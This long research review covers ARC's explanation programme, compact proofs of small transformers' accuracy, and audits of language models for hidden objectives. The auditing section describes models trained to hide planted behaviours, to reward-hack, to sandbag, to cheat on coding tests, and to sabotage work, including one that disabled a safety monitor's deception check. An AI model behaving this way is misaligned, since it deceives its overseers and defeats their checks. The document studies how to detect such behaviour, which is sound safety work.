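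GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, which no analysis of the weights could recover, so an explanation of the model has to include the association as a brute fact. But an explanation that also included "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact would be useless for safety, because the good behaviour might be a strategy for gaining power later. Matolcsi sees no principled way to separate acceptable brute facts from unacceptable ones.

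As Matolcsi describes it, ARC's plan avoids drawing a line between what an explanation must cover and what it can leave out. A scoring rule would reward an explanation for covering whatever matters, and an automatic search would improve the explanation until the search had used a fixed fraction of the compute that training took. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can write such a rule. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A rule that rewards deeper explanations would push the search to derive Newton's law of gravity, which the model never learned, and the compute budget might run out before the search reached anything dangerous.

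One defender of the programme responded that training already solves this problem. Lowering the loss determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying this, so a similar search run alongside training might make the same choices. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training uses capacity on whatever improves performance, and explaining a hidden plan need not improve performance. The search would therefore have to find such plans reliably while ignoring countless other things that don't affect performance.

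He also points out that much of an AI system's success depends on things outside its weights, such as a working Python interpreter or an accurate web page. ARC answered as it had about correlated prompts, that an explanation needs to include only information encoded in the model. Matolcsi couldn't see how to reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining why the model really succeeds, rather than why that information would lead one to expect success.

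AlgZoo avoids this problem because its inputs come from an exact formula and the task has an exact definition, so the accuracy is a mathematical fact. Matolcsi accepts these networks as a warm-up, but worries that studying them skips the questions he thinks will decide whether the programme works. He wrote that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a single method that explained several networks on different tasks, but would learn much less from success on the second-largest-number task alone.

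An ARC researcher who replied to him first defended a more modest aim, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that convincingly applies to neural networks and would probably be useful for something. The researcher later conceded that any realistic safety application will involve empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still expected the problem of handling these regularities to become more concrete once there was a working notion of explanation, but agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel.

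Christiano's recent account describes more clearly what success would look like. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations. In his example, a chess-playing model sometimes stops trying to win. The explanation would give a lower estimate of the model's chance of winning in those games, but it would never include the fact that the model had stopped trying. He wants the methods to handle larger models by using more compute, without dropping detail, and says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

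### Recording structure during training

ARC's proposal to build explanations during training has become more specific since Matolcsi left. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher describes a process that monitors training, detects structure as it enters the weights, and passes it to the estimator as advice. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that probability.

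The argument for monitoring training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Monitoring training might still make it possible to record the algorithm as it forms.

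The content of the advice is an open question. The researcher's best guess is some form of compression. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program means repeating the training, so more useful advice might add progressively longer and faster programs.

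None of this works yet, even on a small scale. The researcher says that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure on simple examples would be a major warning sign.

### Inputs from the real world

Even a complete explanation of a model would have to be combined with a description of its inputs. We can learn only by observation how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. ARC usually objects to sampling because training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. The outside world hasn't been shaped this way, except where attackers plant bad data, so ARC is willing to learn the input distribution from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically.

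Using the known shape of the input distribution can make estimates of rare failures more precise. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Running the model on 10,000 inputs would produce about 13 failures, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 27% of the true rate. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate from the normal distribution, would reduce the standard error to about 3% of the true rate.

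The gain comes from knowing that the inputs are normally distributed, and no such formula describes real prompts. Developers could train a generative model to imitate the prompts and treat it as the input distribution. But that model would be another large network full of empirical regularities, which ARC would also have to explain. The researcher says ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about such problems, though it now sees them as well-defined technical questions.

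### How likely the programme is to succeed

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. The second goal includes separating what a model has learned about its environment from the computation it performs, a distinction Matolcsi thought ARC had no way to draw.

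The estimate depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have studied. Matolcsi considers the Hadamard conjecture a possible exception. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues at ARC found no simple argument for why it should be true.

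The riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search on the scale of training could explain what training produced. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely. The AlgZoo networks are some evidence against it, because training found the 432 weights but ARC's researchers have not been able to explain them. However, the researchers worked largely by hand, and the bet is about automated search.

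Matolcsi put the probability of the full programme succeeding at about zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

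## Proving a lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy

A proven lower bound on a network's accuracy can be too low but never too high, whereas a mechanistic estimate can err in either direction. While ARC was developing its theory of explanations, it funded a project that used an understanding of a network's internals to construct proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

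### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,\mathbf{t}) \sim D}\left[f(l, M(\mathbf{t}))\right] \ge b.$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the input sequence, $l$ is the correct answer, and $f$ scores the network's output. Gross and his co-authors let $f$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the left side is the network's accuracy over $D$. Their main experiment uses sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and $D$ makes all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, equally likely.

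The proof consists of a computer program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network gives the lower bound $b$. The run is far longer than the argument, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the FLOPs in the run. They don't count the time it took to find the proof.

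Since the argument covers all possible weights, one program works for every network of the same architecture. If a network works differently than the program's author expected, the program returns a bound that is low but still valid. Gross and colleagues ran their programs on 151 networks, which differed only in their random seeds and had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Every proof has a gap because it uses exact real numbers, while computers round. The researchers think existing methods could bound the rounding error, but they left this for future work.

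The baseline proof runs the network on one sequence after another, without using any understanding of how it works. The computation required grows in proportion to the bound, so proving at least 95% accuracy means running it on 95% of the sequences.

### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one layer with a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the numbers in the sequence. Gross and colleagues split the network's calculation into three paths. The first determines how much attention each number receives, which is its weight in the average. The second determines what the head does with the numbers it attends to. The third skips the head and passes the last number in the sequence straight to the output.

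In all 151 networks, how much attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, whatever the last number in the sequence is. The head then copies the number it attends to, raising that number's logit about 22 above the others. The direct path shifts logits by only about 2.5 in either direction. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers left average accuracy practically unchanged.

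By these figures, in the sequence 5, 17, 20, 9, the 20 gets about 98% of the attention and the 17 gets nearly all the rest, so 20 easily has the highest logit. The sequence 19, 19, 20, 19 is much harder. The 20 gets 53% of the attention and the three 19s share 47%, which puts the logit for 20 only about 1.5 above the logit for 19. The direct path is large enough to cancel that lead.

### Replacing sequences with cases

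The first proof to improve on the baseline uses a property of averages. Attention is an average, so a mix of distractors can't do more harm than the worst of them would do if it filled all their places. To show that the network is right on 5, 17, 20, 9, it is enough to check the sequences that keep the 20 and the final 9 and fill the other places with copies of one other number from the sequence. If the network outputs 20 for all of these, it also outputs 20 for the original.

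The program therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number, one distractor and how many copies of the distractor there are. It assumes the numbers come in the worst possible order. This leaves at most about a million cases, which share most of their matrix calculations. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. It takes about 34 million FLOPs, roughly four million times fewer than running every sequence, and proves a lower bound on accuracy that averages 95.3% over the 151 networks.

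In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross says that this step needs surprisingly little insight. The person writing the proof only has to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and can treat everything else as error.

The cubic proof's advantage over running every input grows with the length of the sequence. For sequences of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ FLOPs, or $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof finished in under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%, compared with 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten. These longer tasks involved another 604 networks.

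### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A program that runs in less than cubic time can't consider every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 such programs, for a total of 102 proof strategies. The shorter programs group all distractors well below the largest number and assume the worst copying error among them. Some also replace the attention calculation with an approximation in which only a number's size matters, and bound the approximation's error.

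Splitting a calculation into parts and assuming the worst for each loosens the bound, by an amount that depends heavily on the split. Suppose a network's margin is $y + (z - y)$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10 and $z$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. The margin equals $z$, so it is never below −0.1. A program that minimises the two terms separately gets $0 + (-10.1) = -10.1$, because it sets $y$ to 0 in one term and to 10 in the other. The researchers avoid this by moving the part of the second term that depends on $y$ into the first, so the two cancel before minimising. This rearrangement, called the "mean+diff trick", doubled the average bound in the sub-cubic proofs.

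The table gives average bounds over the 151 networks for four-number sequences.

| Proof strategy | FLOPs | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified to a few main directions | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
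| Sub-cubic, with attention checked in time proportional to its parameters | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The FLOP counts of the sub-cubic proofs barely differ at this size. Their costs would separate with a larger vocabulary or a wider network.

### Understanding and proof length

The last column of the table gives the researchers' measure of how little each proof relies on understanding. It counts the numbers someone would still have to calculate if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true. The proof that runs every sequence assumes nothing about that structure and treats the network as a table of 64 logits for each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ entries. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ numbers unexplained.

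Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Because the researchers didn't know a simpler way to describe the head's copying, they found no way to check it without multiplying out the matrices. They also learned a little about the network from the proofs. For instance, replacing the direct path by its average over the last number barely changed the bounds, so the direct path must depend very little on that number.

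Gross and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Several sub-cubic proofs treat the attention matrix as if it had only the component that tracks size. In the trained networks this component was on average about 620 times as large as the next, but the ratio varied from one network to another. Networks with a higher ratio fit the explanation better and tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type. In the type with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

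Across all types of proof, the ones that use the most understanding of the network are the shortest and have the loosest bounds. Unless the network is exactly as simple as its explanation, shortening the calculation discards detail, and the bound has to allow for the worst effect that detail could have.

*Evaluating Explanations* and several of the later papers use compact proofs mainly to grade explanations. Gross told Filan that his project began as an attempt to get proofs but shifted toward measurement because proofs about networks are so hard to get. He thinks a proof would also make a good target for automated interpretability. An AI system that labels neurons can produce plausible labels that are wrong, but it can't fake a short proof of a tight bound.

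### Why small errors ruin a bound

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, each consisting of a simple main part and a remainder that looks random. The remainders have little effect on the product, but proving this with little computation requires bounding their effect without multiplying out the matrices. A proof that bounds the remainders separately has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues did this, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so their bound on accuracy was trivial.

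The remainders are structureless noise, and the more of it there is, the further the worst case is from the typical one. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each of size 0.001, affect a network's output. If they all push the same way, they add up to

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10.$$

If their signs are independent and random, they mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1.$$

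The worst-case error is 100 times the typical error. If the right answer leads by 1, a proof that allows for the worst case fails, even though the typical error is too small to change the answer.

The gap between the worst case and the typical case widens with depth. If 10,000 outputs like this one feed into a neuron in the next layer, with weights of equal size and random signs, the worst case grows 10,000-fold and the typical case only 100-fold. The worst case is then 10,000 times the typical case, and after a third such layer it is a million times the typical case.

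Researchers usually test an explanation experimentally by removing the parts of the network it leaves out, setting them to zero or to their average, and checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as the harshest version of this test, because it replaces those parts with whatever values would reduce the network's accuracy most.

For a network this small, multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors cancel. Filan suggested that this might be feasible for large networks too. Gross agreed, but pointed out that larger networks have nonlinear activation functions between their matrices. Multiplying through them requires considering every way the activation functions could respond, which soon takes as much computation as running the network on every input. The researchers suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the noise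 doesn't build up.

### Modular addition

Their transformer has no MLP layers, which do most of a typical transformer's nonlinear computation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to an MLP layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained 151 small networks to add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had found the MLP layer's outputs only by running it on every pair of inputs.

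Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve built from cosines. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the layer adds them up. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the area of a narrow rectangle can't differ much from the area under its part of the curve. Adding up the largest possible error for each rectangle takes one pass over the neurons and bounds the layer's error on every pair of inputs without trying any of them.

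For the network the researchers studied most closely, the proven upper bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency of the cosine. The actual error, found by trying every input, was 3% to 5%. The bound is more than ten times too loose because it adds up the sizes of the errors from all the rectangles. Where one rectangle covers too much area, its neighbour often covers too little, and the researchers knew no computationally efficient way to account for this cancellation.

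An error bound below 100% for one layer shows that the explanation captures some of what that layer does, but it doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. The explanation also fit some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron wrote the same frequency it read, as the explanation requires.

### Group operations

A network that combines permutations gave the approach a sharper test, because two research teams had already published different explanations of it. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network takes two rearrangements and returns the combined one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third explanation that combines the other two. (Wilson Wu later worked on the random networks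 described earlier.)

The program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network in which the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer is the same for every pair of inputs, so a single run measures it. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the copy's. Wherever the gap is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

On 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying all 14,400 input pairs took 2.20 seconds. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but proved nothing for about half. The average bound was 50.4%. A program the same researchers built from one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network.

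The researchers found that many of the failures occurred in networks that departed from the explanation. In some, a quantity varied across a group of neurons when it should have been constant. Others lacked some of the neurons that the explanation requires. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither defect.

According to Wu and colleagues, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one may only show that the proof relied on too many worst-case assumptions. The earlier explanation did identify real properties of the neurons, even though it led to no useful bound. Experiments that alter a network's internals and observe the effect can instead support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments that one of the earlier teams had used to support its explanation, but on a network for which that explanation couldn't be true, and the results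 came out in the same direction.

### Attempts on larger models

For all these proofs, someone had to study a network and write a program for it by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, published in June 2026 with Gross among its contributors, describes a way to automate this work using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activity of many layers from a single list of active features. A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof could work for any model that has a crosscoder.

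The recipe follows the error through the network. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after layer $l-1$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can stretch a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the crosscoder makes there. With a stretch of 3 and a new error of 0.1 at every layer, the bound goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 in four layers.

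Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The recipe uses the strongest feature at each neuron as the explanation and counts the rest as error. In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple English stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input to a typical neuron. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 92% when the reconstruction error was allowed to grow by a quarter. The recipe now gives useful bounds for a single MLP layer, but its bounds for the whole model are still vacuous.

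Gross is more hopeful than ARC about proofs for large networks. In the March 2025 interview, he said he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He described projects that make a network easier to prove things about by fine-tuning it to suppress noise that serves no function. Noise from circuits that the network uses elsewhere is harder to remove, because removing it would damage those circuits. He suggested replacing random arrangements in the network, which happen to cause little interference, with systematic ones whose interference is easy to bound. The crosscoder penalty is a step in this direction, though it changes the crosscoder and not the model.

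Other researchers work with larger models by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies a model of GPT-2's size by removing its normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. The paper then verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks, over a list of 1,280 prompts. A computer could run that many prompts in moments, so the proof is more useful for checking the explanation than for covering more inputs. The proof applies to the modified model, not the original.

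*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews that work alongside compact proofs and finds that both are still applied to small models.

### Guarantees on average, near one input and with high probability

A compact proof differs from the guarantees that most research on verifying neural networks has produced, such as local robustness certificates, which cover only a neighbourhood of one input. For example, a certificate might establish that changing any pixels of a particular photograph by less than 1% each will not alter the network's label for it. The usual method computes the range of possible values at each layer in turn, but it overestimates these ranges. If $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, range arithmetic gives $x - x$ a range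 from −0.2 to 0.2 instead of 0, because it treats the two terms as independent.

A local certificate shows that a network's label won't change within a small region around one input. It doesn't show that the label is right, or anything about inputs outside that region. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such certificates to a network's internal mechanisms, and can show that a mechanism found on one input persists throughout a small region around that input. The method doesn't handle replacing one word with another, which limits its use for language models.

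Randomized smoothing also covers a neighbourhood, but it changes the classifier and relies on sampling. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives this answer with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then the smoothed answer is provably the same for every input within a distance of

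$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so it must be estimated from samples. Suppose the network gives the same answer on 10,000 noisy copies of an input. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 1.6 for $\sigma = 0.5$. There is a 0.1% risk that unlucky sampling made the radius too large. The method scales well because it treats the network as a black box, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier.

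| Guarantee | Inputs covered | System covered | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | The average over $D$ | The network itself | Certain, apart from rounding or a mistake in the proof |
| Local robustness certificate | Every input near a given one | The network itself | The same |
| Randomized smoothing | Every input near a given one | A smoothed version | High probability, from sampling |
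| Test record with no failures | The average over $D$ | The network itself | High probability, from sampling |

Sampling is much better than a compact proof at estimating average accuracy. Testing ten thousand random sequences would put the average network's failure rate near 0.08%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. The cubic proof shows that the rate is at most 4.7%, or about 790,000 sequences, when the real number of failures is about 13,000. A loose bound is particularly unhelpful for rare failures, because a proof that a model behaves well at least 95.3% of the time doesn't rule out a failure on one input in 25.

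The proof works by cases. For each case, the cubic program either verifies that the network is right or counts the case as wrong. If the input distribution changes, the program can reweight the cases without running the network again, so its average is less fragile than one from a test set. Gross and colleagues point out that their $D$ covers every valid sequence, so the proof can also bound accuracy under any other distribution over these sequences. But the new bound may be poor. It would be zero if an adversary sent only sequences that the program couldn't verify, even if the network answered them all correctly.

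### Treating the remainder heuristically

Most of the looseness in the bound comes from assuming the worst case for the noise, so Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption. Gross described to Filan a hybrid in which someone proves what they can about the structured part of a network and uses sampling or a heuristic argument for the rest. He offered this as his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's.

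ARC has tried the heuristic approach on the same transformers. A draft by Gabriel Wu follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. In the example of the 10,000 errors, if the errors are presumed independent, a lead of 1 is ten standard deviations, and the estimated chance of failure is about $10^{-23}$.

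A hidden pattern would ruin this estimate, as in the earlier examples. If 55% of the errors push against the right answer and 45% push for it, the total is

$$(5{,}500 - 4{,}500) \times 0.001 = 1,$$

which cancels the lead completely. Anyone who counts fixed signs will notice the imbalance, but signs that depend on the input may line up only on rare inputs, like the engineering assistant's shared trigger.

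Dropping the worst-case treatment also makes it riskier to accept explanations from an untrusted source. Wu and colleagues' program takes the explanation as an input and returns a valid lower bound even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation from a careless researcher, or from an AI system trying to make a model look safe, could only make the bound looser. With a heuristic estimate, someone could skew the result by searching only for arguments that favor one conclusion.

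Filan proposed a compromise that keeps some of this protection. A program could calculate a random sample of the entries in a matrix product and use them to bound how many of the others are large. The transformer's attention matrix has 4,096 entries, one for each pairing of the last number in a sequence with a number it can attend to. If 300 random entries are all small, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the entries, or about 40, are large. Each pair occurs in about one sequence in 1,400, so 40 large entries could affect at most about 3% of sequences.

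The same 300 checks would give the same 1% bound for a matrix with billions of entries. They would also work if an adversary had chosen the weights, because the randomness comes from the program's choice of entries to check, not from the network. But the adversary could still choose inputs that use the 40 entries the program may have missed.

Gross thought that even a naive version might work, but he hadn't worked out the details. Different paths through a network share some matrices, so their errors may be related, and someone would have to decide how to combine the samples. In March 2025 he was still looking for a collaborator.

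## Searching a model for a hidden objective and finding nothing

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has no hidden objective, so auditors search for one. They question the model, read its training data and examine its activations for signs of an aim its developers didn't intend. If they find one, a few transcripts may be enough to convince other people, but finding nothing could mean either that the model has no hidden objective or that the auditors missed it.

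### Three claims behind a clean result

To study such searches, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each. Some of these models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. An auditor who searched one of them and found nothing might report any of these claims:

| Claim | What it takes to support it | What it leaves open |
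|---|---|---|
| The mechanism was inactive on the tested inputs. | Outputs and activations from those inputs | Every other input |
| The mechanism is not in the explained part of the network. | Correct descriptions of the parts that somebody has studied | The rest of the network |
| The mechanism is nowhere in the weights. | A complete explanation of the network | Nothing, if the explanation is right |

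If nobody in the audit said they worked at Anthropic, the claim about the tested inputs would be true but would provide little evidence about other inputs. If the audit used 50 prompts drawn independently from $D$, the $3/n$ rule would show only that the mechanism is active on less than about 6% of inputs.

Looking inside the network doesn't remove this dependence on inputs. One of the AuditBench tools lists the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model, but only those strongly active on 50 fixed, generic prompts. It could therefore leave out a feature for Anthropic researchers even if the autoencoder had one. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped to find this behaviour.

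A claim about the weights would hold for every input, but it requires an explanation of the whole network. More testing can't replace that explanation because, under the cryptographic assumptions mentioned earlier, a network can contain a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

### An auditing game

To measure how often a search succeeds, researchers need a model with a flaw that they know about and the auditors don't. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, which is then called a model organism, and other teams try to work out what the flaw is.

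The planted objective was reward hacking. During training, a second network called a reward model often scores a language model's answers by predicting how people would rate them. Reward models make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit these errors instead of giving answers that people prefer. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have this objective and to keep it secret.

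Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. One technique from the study has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned not to mention its objective in the assistant's replies may still mention it when writing as the user. Another technique removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text.

Three out of four is a detection rate of 75%, but with only four trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also searched the same model, so the result can't show how detection varies between flaws.

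People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. Interpretability tools and training data search were both key to winning.

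A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs failed independently and somebody recognised every correct answer, just four would be enough to reach 43%. Either the runs tended to fail for the same reasons or the combining step lost correct findings. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agents, so the success rate on a new model may be lower.

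The search is easier when auditors know what they're looking for. A different agent, which builds tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies, could tell models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent, given no target, provoked models in hundreds of conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

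### Detection rates by tool

AuditBench covers many more flaws than the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about specific laws that regulate AI. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to admit to the behaviour.

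The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
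| Writing the user's messages, with a second model setting up many conversations | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four groups of models, made almost no difference on another, and lowered it by about four percentage points on the other two. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Studies generally report lower detection rates when a model's makers trained it to conceal its flaw.

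The agent sometimes missed the flaw even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In a real audit, this would have been recorded as finding nothing.

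These rates probably overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. It was told there was a planted behaviour to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which of them, if any, was true. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

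### False alarms

Detecting a flaw counts for little if the auditor would also have flagged a model without it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with three saboteurs and two benign models, all variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained the saboteurs to damage Anthropic's own work but not to hide it. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur got it running by disabling its check for deception.

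An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of them into one report. The average scores didn't help identify the saboteurs either, because the benign models also misbehaved more than a released model does. The human auditor found the other two, which were openly sabotaging Anthropic, by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

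The sample is too small to give useful rates. With all three saboteurs caught, the true detection rate could still be as low as 29%. With no false alarms on two benign models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 84%.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They asked a team at the UK AI Security Institute to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They gave some benign models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to see whether the team would mistake these for signs of sandbagging. In the first phase, the team flagged all three benign models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single team are too few to estimate detection rates.

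### How far a clean audit should move belief

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit detects 75% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 5% of models that have none. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective. The audit misses 25 of these and correctly clears 855 of the other 900. That is 880 cleared models, so the chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective is 25/880, or about 2.8%.

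In general, with a prior probability $p$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the probability after a clean audit is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The result depends heavily on $d$. If the tools catch only 20% of the hidden objectives that arise naturally, the audit misses 80 of the 100 and clears 935 models in total. The chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective is then 80/935, or about 8.6%, only slightly lower than before the audit.

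The next table keeps the 10% prior and the 5% false-alarm rate, and treats the published success rates as if they were detection rates.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Three of the four human teams | 2.8% |
| 58% | The best tool in AuditBench | 4.7% |
| 42% | Anthropic's agents, combined | 6.4% |
| 35.5% | Chat alone in AuditBench | 7.0% |
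| 20% | Assumed for naturally arising flaws | 8.6% |
| 13% | A single Anthropic agent | 9.2% |

The confidence interval for the human teams, 19% to 99%, covers almost all of this range. Even if planted and natural flaws were equally easy to find, four trials would be too few to establish whether a clean audit should leave the reviewer at 8.6% or below 0.1%.

False alarms matter less for a clean result than for a flagged one. If the audit wrongly flagged half of all benign models instead of 5%, the 2.8% would rise to 5.3%. But an audit that flags benign models as often as flawed ones gives no information, so a clean result should leave the reviewer's estimate at 10%.

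A clean audit can't greatly lower a reviewer's estimated probability that a model has a hidden objective unless the audit's detection rate is close to 100%. Lowering that probability from 10% to 0.1% would require an audit that misses only about one hidden objective in 117. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing such a low miss rate would take about 350 planted flaws, all of them detected. Lowering the probability to one in a million would take about 350,000.

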